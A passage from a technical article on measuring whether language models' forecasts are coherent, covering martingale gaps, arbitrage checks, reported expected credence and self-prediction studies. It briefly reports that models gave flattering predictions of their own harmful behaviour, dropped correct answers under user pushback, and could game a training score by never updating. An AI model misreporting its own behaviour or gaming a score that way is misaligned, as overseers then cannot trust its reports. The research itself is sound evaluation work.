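The infection predictor that ignores negative results has c = 0.30, q = 0.38, a = 0.632 and b = 0.30. Its gap of 0.126 gives a frequentist score of 0.21 and an arbitrage score of 0.017, so it fails both tests. With probabilities like these, a predictor fails the frequentist test when its gap reaches about 0.08 and the arbitrage test when it reaches about 0.09.

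OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, exceeded the arbitrage threshold on 47 percent of the ExpEvidence sets from forecasting sites and 45 percent of those from news articles. It failed the frequentist measure on 69 percent of the forecasting-site sets and 63 percent of the news sets.

These rates probably overstate how badly o1-mini weighs evidence. It also exceeded the arbitrage threshold on 56 and 53 percent of the paraphrase pairs, in which both questions mean the same thing. Its answers were evidently so unstable that many of its ExpEvidence failures could be noise. Paleka and colleagues left estimating each forecaster's noise to future work. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length before answering, exceeded the threshold on only 27 percent of the news-based sets.

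They also tested whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The next table shows how strongly violations correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. The Cond check requires F(P) × F(Q given P) to equal F(P and Q).

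| Check | Site questions, arbitrage | Site questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes ExpEvidence. It fails Cond, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why Cond tracks accuracy better, since a weak forecaster can do well on ExpEvidence by staying near 0.5. But the sample of forecasters was small, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

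### Does making forecasts consistent make them more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's forecast. It queries the model on the related questions, finds the consistent set of probabilities that a trader would use to guarantee the largest profit, and returns that set's probability for the original question. They tested it on GPT-4o-mini, whose uncorrected Brier score was 0.185.

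| Check used for the correction | Violations of that check: before, after one round, after four | Brier score: after one round, after four |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: P and not-P sum to one | 0.036, 0.012, 0.004 | 0.204, 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013, 0.006, 0.002 | 0.176, 0.175 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015, 0.008, 0.007 | 0.172, 0.173 |

Correcting the forecasts made them more consistent on every check used for correction, but not reliably more accurate. Correcting for negation made them less accurate and, after four rounds, more than doubled the violations of the Cond check.

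The predictor that ignores negative tests shows how a correction can do harm. Only its answer after a negative result is wrong, but the correction spreads the inconsistency over all four answers:

| Answer | Before correction | After correction | Coherent predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, directly | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Positive test | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Infection, given a positive test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
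| Infection, given a negative test | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The corrected answers are consistent, but three correct answers have become worse, including the direct answer that ArbitrageForecaster would return.

The better Brier scores with ExpEvidence might come from averaging more answers, because each round adds three. For a fair comparison, the uncorrected model would need the same number of extra attempts. Paleka and colleagues estimate that applying all ten checks in four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with GPT-4o-mini.

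Later results are more encouraging. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applies a different method to a GPT-5.1 forecaster that can look up information, and reports statistically significant improvements in every measure of accuracy and consistency. The method also significantly beat every alternative, including an average of ten independent forecasts of the same event, on accuracy, consistency or both.

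Training a model to forecast can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a reward. The training lowered the model's average ExpEvidence arbitrage score from 0.041 to 0.034, but its Negation score got worse.

Developers could instead penalize inconsistency directly during training. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tested this in a small experiment, and the training removed the measured incoherence and raised accuracy on factual questions. But according to the paper, larger models may look more coherent partly because their answers are more confident and less informative. For example, a model that gives every claim a probability of zero passes ExpEvidence, as does one that always answers 0.5.

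### Inferring a hidden state from records

In an October 2026 preprint, Potash ran the averaging check on seven recent models, using four families of items. The tester lists the possible values of a hidden state, but the model has to work out from records in the prompt how likely each one is.

| Family | What the model reads | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports on a claim from one to three sources, with their track records | Whether one source is careful or careless |
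| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults is present |
| HoVer | A claim split into linked parts, with reports on each part | Whether the linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |
| Causal | Counts of outcomes under two treatments | A background factor that affects both treatment and outcome |

HoVer is an existing set of claims that take several facts to verify. For this test, a language model replaced the real names with invented ones so that the seven models couldn't answer from memory. Every item has an exact correct answer, so coherence and accuracy can be scored separately.

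One source item asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Such claims are true 30 percent of the time. Careful sources are right in 85 percent of their reports and careless ones in 55 percent, and 65 percent of sources are careful. Two sources, including the Vigoum Gazette, report that the plant will not close, and a third reports that it will. The prompt also gives the sources' track records. The correct answers are:

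- The probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258, so the probability that it is careless is 0.742.
- The probability of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless.
- The average is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which equals the correct direct answer.

The model answers these five questions in separate calls. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the average. If a model got every part right but gave 0.35 as its direct answer, its residual would be −0.62 − (−0.81), or about +0.20. This sign convention is the reverse of the martingale gap's, so a positive residual means the direct answer is higher than the average.

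The table shows the main results, which exclude the causal family. The persistent part is what remains after the method described earlier removes the noise from three rewordings.

| Model | Mean size of residual, log-odds | Same, percentage points | Persistent part (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 | $4 |
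| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 | $18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 | $53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 | $70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 | $15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 | $54 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 | $1 |

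The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is not statistically significant. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

These gaps are much smaller than those o1-mini often showed, but we can't conclude that models have improved by that much. Potash's prompts contain everything needed to answer, while someone forecasting the next election has to decide which of many facts matter.

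### Calculation or judgment?

The source, diagnostic and HoVer items come in two versions. The full version states every probability, as in the textile example. The qualitative version uses phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful", so the model has to supply the numbers.

On the full source and diagnostic items, every model's mean residual was at most 0.055. This mainly shows that the models can calculate, because the prompt determines one correct number for each question and correct answers always satisfy the law of total probability. A short program that applied Bayes' rule would have a residual of zero without having any opinions about sources or machines.

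On the qualitative items, a model can calculate each answer correctly and still be incoherent. Suppose an inspection log says a worn bearing "usually" lowers the pressure. The model might treat "usually" as 0.70 when asked which fault is present and as 0.85 when asked whether the machine will fail. Either reading is reasonable, but the two answers then come from different distributions.

Residuals were largest on the qualitative HoVer items, which combine vague wording with several linked claims. They reached 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini, compared with 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.23 for Opus. Vague wording alone wasn't the main difficulty, since six of the seven models had mean residuals between 0.04 and 0.11 on the qualitative diagnostic items. Some models also had large residuals on HoVer when the prompt stated every probability. Haiku's mean residual was 0.38 in that case, which looks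 like a failure of calculation.

In the causal items, the models estimate the probability of an outcome if someone imposed a treatment. In one item, technicians used slow charging mostly for batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer anyway. Of the slow-charged batteries, 59.8 percent kept most of their capacity, but only 52.6 percent of all batteries would do so if technicians charged every one slowly. The models' direct answers almost always matched the averages of their answers for each production line. DeepSeek and GLM each made one mistake, on the same item, where they gave the observed rate instead.

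### Noise, persistent errors and reasoning length

Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but GLM's was mostly noise from rewording the questions, while Gemini's included a larger persistent part that averaging over wordings wouldn't remove. This persistent incoherence was substantial in Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku, at 0.27 to 0.35, and small but detectable in GPT-6.1 Sol.

DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its mean residual because the persistent part is a root-mean-square, which gives more weight to large errors. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but had large errors on a few.

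A fixed correction wouldn't help much, because the direction of a model's errors mostly varies from item to item. Haiku's direct answers were higher than its averages overall and Gemini's were lower, but these tendencies explain little of the persistent part of either model's errors.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, although the developers' settings aren't directly comparable. Grok ran at low effort, and GLM and DeepSeek ran at high effort. A better comparison is between the same model's responses to three wordings of the same question. In that comparison, the correlation between reasoning length and the size of the residual ranged from −0.08 to +0.13 across models, and none of the correlations differed significantly from zero.

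The estimates of persistent incoherence have wide intervals because they come from only 57 items. Potash also introduced the assumed state in only one way.

### Do larger residuals mean less accurate answers?

Within each model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the truth. The rank correlation between residual size and error size ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A tester could therefore use the residual to flag doubtful answers without knowing the correct answers.

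Part of this correlation is mechanical, as Potash acknowledges. If the direct answer and the average differ by 0.5 log-odds, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, this alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37, close to Haiku's result. The errors may share a cause, such as misreading "usually", which would weaken the mechanical part. Differences in difficulty between items would strengthen the correlation.

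Direct answers with residuals above 0.5 had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with residuals of at most 0.1. The ratios for GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus mean little, because GPT-6.1 Sol had only two answers with residuals above 0.5 and Opus had only four. Whether the direct answer or the average of the conditional answers was further from the truth varied between models.

### Evidence that the model writes itself

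In both Paleka and colleagues' test and Potash's, the experimenter chooses the two or three outcomes and the model states a probability for each. The results therefore apply to an average over listed outcomes, not to the sampled expectation s. A model could give coherent probabilities for a proposition like "the Gazette is careful" and still update badly on an unexpected detail in an inspection report.

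Kim and colleagues sample the evidence from the model, but each piece is a single letter. *Martingale Score* (2025) comes closer to free text by testing whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief changes during its written reasoning. None of these studies has a model write many possible reports from an outside source, read each one as if it had arrived, and average the resulting credences.

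Cost is probably not the obstacle. Each sample takes two calls, one to write the evidence and one to answer the question. At the average cost per call in Potash's runs, the 210 samples needed to detect a gap of 0.05 in the infection example would cost about $1 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $14 with DeepSeek. Long reports would cost more. Sampling from unaltered probabilities is harder with most reasoning models, but a tester could do it by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

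## Can a model report its expected future credence directly?

A tester can avoid generating evidence by asking the model for its expected future credence. This takes a single call, and the answer is the reported expectation r. But small changes to the question change the correct answer, and a model can often answer correctly without any information about how it will update.

### Wording the question

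For the infection test, a tester could write: "Tomorrow you will read whether the laboratory result is positive or negative. What probability do you expect to give to infection after reading it? Average over the possible results, weighting each by how likely you think it is." The last sentence matters because "expect" can also mean "think most likely". The table gives the coherent infection predictor's correct answers to this and some similar questions.

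| Question | Quantity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The full question above | Mean of the later credence | 0.30 |
| "What probability will you most likely give after reading the result?" | Most probable later credence | 0.097 |
| "What probability will you give if the result is positive?" | One posterior credence | 0.632 |
| "Is your probability more likely to rise or fall?" | Direction of the change | Fall, with a 62 percent chance |
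| "What probability should a rational forecaster expect to hold?" | Mean for an ideal reasoner | 0.30 |

A coherent predictor can think its credence will probably fall, as long as the less likely rise would be larger. The question about a rational forecaster has the same answer as the full question, but a model can answer it from textbook knowledge because it isn't about the model itself.

A question about a model's credence at a later date has to cover all the evidence that might arrive by then. "What probability do you expect to give on 1 March 2027 that the bridge will reopen on time?" doesn't specify what the model will have read. A model with fixed weights learns nothing by waiting, so the tester should add something like "after reading every news report about the bridge published before that date". To sample s for this question, the tester has to generate the whole series of reports.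 The word "you" is also ambiguous if the developer might replace the model before March, since its successor is a different predictor.

The tester can also ask about further reasoning: "You will receive no new information, but you will reason about this question for another 2,000 words. What probability do you expect to give at the end?" The three-line proof doesn't cover this case because there is no new observation to condition on. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves a similar result for an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has worked out whether they are true. In the long run, its current probabilities match the ones it expects to assign after more computation.

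To check a language model's report of its expected credence after further thought, the tester samples reasoning instead of evidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. These models' credences could therefore change considerably without any new evidence.

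The tester must also decide how to read the number. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared ways of reading the one-digit ratings that eight models gave of their own states. The most probable digit was nearly always one of a few values. An average of the digits, weighted by their token probabilities, tracked the models' internal states more closely. A tester who can't see token probabilities can ask for r several times and average the answers.

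### Four ways to produce the answer

The imaginary predictor that ignores negative results has c = 0.30 and s = 0.426. Its report depends on how it produces the number.

| How the model produces r | What it does in the example | r |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its current answer | Gives c again | 0.30 |
| Calculates over listed outcomes | Averages 0.632 and 0.097, the posteriors that Bayes' rule gives | 0.30 |
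| Predicts its own behavior | Averages 0.632 and 0.30, the answers it will really give | 0.426 |
| Forecasts a change that evidence doesn't cause | Expects a worried doctor to talk it up by 0.05 | 0.35 |

To detect repetition, the tester can plant a false earlier answer, for example by telling the model it gave 0.45 a moment ago. If r moves to 0.45, the model is probably copying. The prompt should present the planted number as the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tends to stick with its own earlier answer when that answer is visible, but this tendency almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

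Except in this control, the tester should hide c from the model, as in the sampling procedure. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models' probabilities often broke basic rules across separate conversations, but stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

Calculation is harder to distinguish from repetition because both give 0.30 here. To tell them apart, the tester needs claims where the average of the model's listed answers differs from its direct credence. For the earlier predictor that gives a positive result a probability of 0.50, a report of 0.30 suggests that it repeated its direct credence, and a report near 0.364 suggests that it calculated the average of its listed answers. Written reasoning may also show the calculation, though a model can calculate without writing anything down.

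To test for self-prediction, the tester compares r with s on claims where s differs from both c and the listed average. Agreement isn't enough, because another model might predict the same number from general knowledge of how language models behave. The tester should give a second model the same information and have it forecast the first model's credence. Asking the original model about "a capable AI model" instead of "you" also helps. If these controls predict s equally well, r contains no special knowledge of the model that gave it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking inside the network for computation shared by a decision and the report about it.

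To find out whether a model expects its credence to change without evidence, the tester has to ask about inputs that contain none. The tester can ask what credence the model expects to hold after reading an irrelevant passage, or after a user insists that the patient is infected without giving a reason. An answer other than the current credence c shows that the model expects such inputs to change its credence.

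This expectation could be right. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 65.7 percent of cases when another party tried to persuade it by appealing to empathy. *BASIL* (2025) gives a way to compare such shifts with the ones Bayes' rule would justify. If the doctor in the example will be part of the conversation, the tester has to include the doctor when sampling s, because otherwise r and s describe different situations.

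### Why the mean is a weak question

A coherent predictor can answer the question about the mean perfectly by repeating c, with no self-knowledge.

A slightly incoherent model can also do well by copying its direct credence, c. Suppose a tester measures the model's direct credences in many claims and finds them spread evenly between 0 and 1, with martingale gaps that have a standard deviation of 0.05. Copies of c would then have a correlation of about 0.985 with s, even though they contain no information about the gaps.

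The tester should instead check whether r − c predicts s − c. Each difference needs its own independent reading of c, because a shared error would make the differences appear related even if the model is only copying.

### Asking how far the credence will move

Questions about the size of the change are harder to answer by copying. The tester could ask: "By how many percentage points will your probability move when you read the result, on average, counting rises and falls alike?" For the coherent infection predictor, the expected absolute change is

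0.38 × 0.332 + 0.62 × 0.203 = 0.25.

The standard deviation of its later credence is the square root of V, or 0.26. The predictor that ignores negative results has the same direct credence, but its expected absolute change is only 0.13.

A current credence doesn't determine the expected movement. At c = 0.30, a useless test doesn't move a coherent predictor, while a test that always settles the question moves it by 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42 on average. To estimate where its expected movement falls in that range, a model needs information about the test and about how it will respond to the result.

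The absolute change and the standard deviation are close here because the two possible moves are similar in size. They are far apart in the earlier example of a newspaper that might uncover fraud, where the model's credence has a 1 percent chance of rising from 0.05 to 0.95. The expected absolute change there is 0.018 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so the tester has to say which one the model should report.

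The tester can check both answers against the same samples used for s. In the infection example, with 100 samples, the standard error is about 0.006 for the expected absolute change and 0.026 for the mean. This precision requires accurate values of c(E). If the tester has only one yes/no answer after each result and counts it as 1 or 0, the coherent predictor's average distance from 0.30 is 0.42 for any test, even a useless one. Noise in c(E) also inflates the squared change.

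*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) chooses what to ask next by having a model simulate possible answers to each candidate question and calculating how much they would reduce its uncertainty on average. A model that could accurately report how far it expects its credence to move would give similar information without the simulation.

Some reports about how a credence will move can be recognized as incoherent without any sampling. Joe Carlsmith explains in an essay on predictable changes of mind that nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their credence will later double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will rise tenfold. Suppose a model with c = 0.30 reports a 60 percent chance that its credence will reach 0.60. Those cases alone would contribute at least 0.36 to its expected credence, more than its current 0.30.

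A model can't report the expected movement in its credence by simply copying its current credence, but it can still calculate the answer. It can list the two results, apply Bayes' rule and get 0.25 without predicting its own behavior, so the controls for self-prediction are still necessary.

### Scoring the report

A tester can score r by the squared difference between r and a later c(E), with lower scores being better. The best report under this rule is s:

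1. The error r − c(E) equals (r − s) + (s − c(E)).
2. Squaring it gives (r − s)² + (s − c(E))² + 2(r − s)(s − c(E)).
3. Over the sampled evidence, the average of s − c(E) is zero, so the last term averages to zero.
4. The expected score is therefore (r − s)² + V, which is smallest when r = s.

The coherent infection predictor has an expected squared error of 0.067 if it reports 0.30, its expected later credence, and 0.109 if it reports 0.097, its most probable later credence. Scoring by absolute error would reward the wrong report, 0.097, because absolute error favors the median. The expected absolute error would be 0.20 for 0.097 and 0.25 for 0.30.

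For the predictor that ignores negative results, copying c gives an expected score of 0.042, while reporting 0.426 gives 0.026. With enough claims, a tester can compare two ways of producing r using only one sampled c(E) per claim, because V adds the same amount to both scores on average.

Using this score as a training reward would be riskier because a model could improve its score by making its later credences easier to predict. For example, it could get a perfect score of zero by never updating. The developer could reduce this risk by taking c(E) from a frozen copy of the model and training only the reports, but the trained model might then update differently from the copy.

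### The same answer with different weight behind it

To report accurately how far its credence will move, a model needs information about how firmly it holds that credence now. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a belief's content, its current prediction, from its weight, the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. An ideal observer who starts with a uniform prior and sees k heads in n coin tosses gives the next toss a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both lead to 0.50, but the next toss will move the first prediction much further.

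They tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the old tosses either as an ordered record or as a summary of the counts, then added 16 new tosses, of which 25 or 75 percent were heads. They measured how strongly the final estimate depended on the old proportion of heads, called a, and how strongly it depended on the new proportion, called S. The weight given to the old tosses is 16 × a/S. For an ideal observer, this equals the number of old tosses in both formats.

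The models gave 64 old tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when shown them as a record, and of 9 to 151 when shown them as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Suppose three ideal observers all give heads a 0.50 chance, based on 9, 64 and 151 tosses respectively. After 12 heads in 16 new tosses, their predictions are 0.65, 0.55 and 0.52. Before the new tosses, each would correctly report an expected future credence of 0.50, so neither c nor r reveals how differently they would respond to new evidence. Asking how much they expect their credence to move would reveal this difference.

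Li and colleagues also paired records and summaries of 64 tosses that led the same model to nearly the same estimate. In four of the six models they ran locally, the summary-based estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based one. In Qwen3.8-27B the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far, and in Qwen3-32B both moved equally. But even Qwen3-32B gave the summary about five times the weight of the record when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, instead of the chance of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would give both questions the same answer.

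The format of the new evidence also matters. In several models, a count of 16 further tosses moved the estimate about twice as far as the same tosses written out. The question "What will you believe after 16 more tosses?" is therefore too vague for these models, and the tester should show the format the tosses will arrive in.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models don't keep track of how much evidence supports a prediction, and instead recover it each time from the text in the prompt. Results with written reasoning support this explanation. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they treated 64 tosses as equivalent to between 58 and 67 in either format. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning the testers couldn't switch off, and Gemini 4 Argon also gave the tosses a weight close to 64 in both formats. The problem may therefore be small for models that reason before answering,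 at least with coin tosses, where the right method is to count.

Smolin and Wilder's main result is more favorable to stated probabilities. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked each model for 16 judgments or decisions, such as stating a probability, placing a bet, or deciding whether to test the patient. They inferred the single degree of belief that best explained the model's answers to that case.

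In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive value of this inferred belief, measured as performance above chance. For example, if chance is 50 percent, the inferred belief ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly, and the stated probability ranks 87 percent correctly, then the stated probability has 37/40, or about 93 percent, of the predictive value. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the inferred belief.

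The two results are compatible because Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's other answers about the same facts, while Li and colleagues added new facts. A stated probability can be a good measure of what a capable model believes now but a poor predictor of how much the next piece of evidence will change that belief.

### Can models predict their own answers?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model trained on examples of that behavior. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions about what it would do, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5 percent accuracy. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior with 31.8 percent accuracy. Before this training, models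 did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

One self-prediction test resembles reporting r because the model must add up its own probabilities. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict an "a" as the second character with probability 0.70. Self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Another model trained on Llama's behavior had an average error of 21.3 points when predicting Llama's answers.

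Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked about a property of its own answer may simulate the answer internally and then work out the property. To produce r this way, a model would have to simulate its answer after each possible result and average the answers. That may be too much for one step, since the models they tested failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write.

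The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent. Of the study's tasks, this is the closest to predicting a future credence, although the follow-up question contains no evidence.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a broader test with nine behavioral evaluations and 12 model configurations, including recent frontier models. In one evaluation, a model answers a question correctly and a user then pushes back. The model has to predict how often it will abandon its correct answers in each subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted zero percent for every subject.

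Across all nine evaluations, the correlation between predicted and measured behavior was:

| Question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the same items | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, with the same items | 0.35 |

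The models' answers about themselves were therefore no better than answers based on general knowledge about AI systems. They were also flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. A model asked for r might similarly underestimate how much an insistent user will sway it.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why their results are worse than Binder and colleagues'. Training can teach a model to report its answer to one prompt because that answer is present in the network while it processes the prompt, whereas a rate across many contexts isn't present in any single computation. The sampled expectation is also an average over many contexts, so on this account it would be hard for a model to report unless the model could simulate or calculate the average. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned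 four models to report their own behavior, the training also changed that behavior, so the reports partly described how the models behaved before training.

Other evidence on how much models know about themselves is mixed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) asked models to give a different answer from the one they would normally give, without showing them that answer. Four models did this on hard science questions in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain, so a model may be able to use c without seeing it in the prompt. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable decision rules they would follow. Predicting an updating rule may be similarly difficult.

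A correct report can also come from clues that anyone could use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that correctly identified its temperature setting after writing a sentence, but another model could infer the setting equally well from the same prompt and sentence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that fine-tuning may teach a model a fact about itself, which it can later recall without monitoring how it makes a decision. Recalling a fact would be enough for a tester who only wants an accurate r, but further training could make the fact false.

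No published experiment appears to compare a model's reported expectation with the average credence it reaches on evidence it generated. Li and colleagues list a closely related question as open: whether a model can predict how strongly it will revise a belief. The self-prediction studies give little reason to trust the reported expectation without checking it, especially for changes caused by social pressure. They don't show whether a model that reasons at length could predict its response to ordinary evidence.

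### One call or several hundred

A report takes one call, while sampling enough evidence to detect a gap of 0.05 in the infection example takes about 420 calls. At the average prices in Potash's runs, a report would cost a fraction of a cent with GPT-6.1 Sol and about three cents with DeepSeek. Averaging ten reports to reduce noise in r would take about a fortieth as many calls as sampling.

Asking for r takes fewer calls than sampling s, but this is useful only if r predicts something that c doesn't. With 100 claims, a tester could ask for r on all of them and sample s on a random 20. This would take about 8,500 calls, 100 of them for the reports, instead of the 42,000 needed to sample s on every claim. If r − c predicts s − c on those 20, the reports can help the tester decide which of the other claims to sample.

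The tester can also use a report of expected movement to plan the sampling, by putting the reported standard deviation into the formula for sample size. The tester should still check the reported value against the first samples, because a value that is too low would make the planned sample too small.

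## What does a gap between the estimates reveal?

A tester can narrow down what has gone wrong by checking which of c, s and r agree for a claim. Suppose the infection predictor has a new fault. It correctly moves to 0.632 after a positive result, but after a negative one it falls only to 0.20 instead of 0.097. Its sampled expectation is then 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.20 = 0.364. The martingale gap is +0.064 because the predictor gives too little weight to the negative result.

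The readings in this table follow from the definitions of the three quantities. They are reasoning, not a published finding.

| Pattern | c | s | r | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | No fault that these numbers can show |
| r = c, but s differs | 0.30 | 0.364 | 0.30 | The model drifts, and its forecast misses the drift |
| r = s, but c differs | 0.30 | 0.364 | 0.364 | The model foresees its drift but hasn't changed its present answer |
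| s = c, but r differs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | The updating is coherent on average, and the self-forecast is wrong |
| All three differ | 0.30 | 0.364 | 0.33 | More than one fault: the model drifts, and its forecast is wrong too |

"Equal" here means that the tester has shown the difference to be smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance. Without this requirement, a noisy measurement of r could make the second, third and fifth patterns look alike.

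The second pattern provides little evidence about self-knowledge, since any drifting model that repeats its direct credence will show it. In the last pattern, a report r of 0.33 is between c and s, so the model may be predicting part of its drift. A report of 0.25 would mean that it predicts drift in the wrong direction.

### Ruling out the procedure first

A gap can come from the test rather than the model, so it makes sense to check the simplest explanations before attributing the gap to the model's judgment.

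The first possible cause of a gap is sampling noise. About 85 samples give an 80 percent chance of detecting the faulty predictor's gap of 0.064. A tester who noticed the gap because it was the largest among many claims should measure it again with fresh samples, because the largest gaps in any batch are partly luck. If a test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm for a coherent predictor, a second test has a one in forty chance of giving another in the same direction.

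Next, the tester should check the sampler. If the model gives a positive result a probability of 0.38, about 38 percent of the sampled results should be positive. At temperature 0.5, only 27 percent would be, and the faulty predictor's measured gap would shrink from +0.064 to +0.018. An altered sampler can therefore hide a real fault as well as make a sound predictor look faulty.

The third possible cause is wording. Suppose c is 0.30 with the original wording but 0.36 and 0.37 with two others, while s stays near 0.364 with all three. Most of the gap then comes from one unusual value of c.

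The fourth possible cause of a gap is the format of the evidence. Replacing the evidence with a neutral passage shows how much of the gap appears without any relevant information. The model may also doubt the report. If its credence after a negative result drops from 0.20 to 0.097 when the prompt says the result comes from a completely reliable check, the model was discounting the laboratory's report. This doubt can be reasonable, but it should also affect the model's predictions. A model that expects infected patients to get a negative report only 20 percent of the time has no reason to discount one.

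If the gap remains after all four checks, it probably comes from inconsistency in the model's judgments. The tester can then state every probability in the prompt as a number to see whether the inconsistency depends on vague language. In Potash's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash's persistent incoherence was 0.35 log-odds with phrases such as "usually" and 0.09 with explicit numbers. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 0.19 for phrases and 0.36 for numbers, so its errors can't all come from interpreting words. The intervals around these estimates are wide.

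### Checking each outcome

The martingale gap adds up errors from all the possible outcomes. To separate them, the tester can use the two ways of calculating the probability that H is true and E occurs:

P(E) × P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H).

The left side uses the model's probability for the evidence and its posterior credence. The right side uses its direct credence and its answer to a new question, such as "If the patient is infected, how likely is a positive result?" The tester should ask for each number in a separate context.

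For the faulty predictor, the two sides agree after a positive result, because 0.38 × 0.632 and 0.30 × 0.80 are both 0.240. After a negative result, the left side is 0.62 × 0.20 = 0.124 and the right side is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060, so the whole gap of 0.064 comes from the negative result.

The differences add up to the martingale gap if the outcomes cover every possibility. The left sides sum to s over the outcomes, and the right sides sum to c because the probabilities of the outcomes given H sum to one.

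Different faults can produce the same gap but different patterns across outcomes. Each row of the next table shows the left side minus the right side after one number in the coherent infection predictor is changed.

| Number changed | Difference, positive result | Difference, negative result | Martingale gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence after a negative result: 0.20 instead of 0.097 | 0 | +0.064 | +0.064 |
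| Probability of a positive result: 0.50 instead of 0.38 | +0.076 | −0.012 | +0.064 |
| Direct credence: 0.236 instead of 0.30 | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 |
| Probability of a positive result if infected: 0.90 instead of 0.80 | −0.030 | +0.030 | 0 |

The last fault leaves no gap at all, although the model's answers contradict each other.

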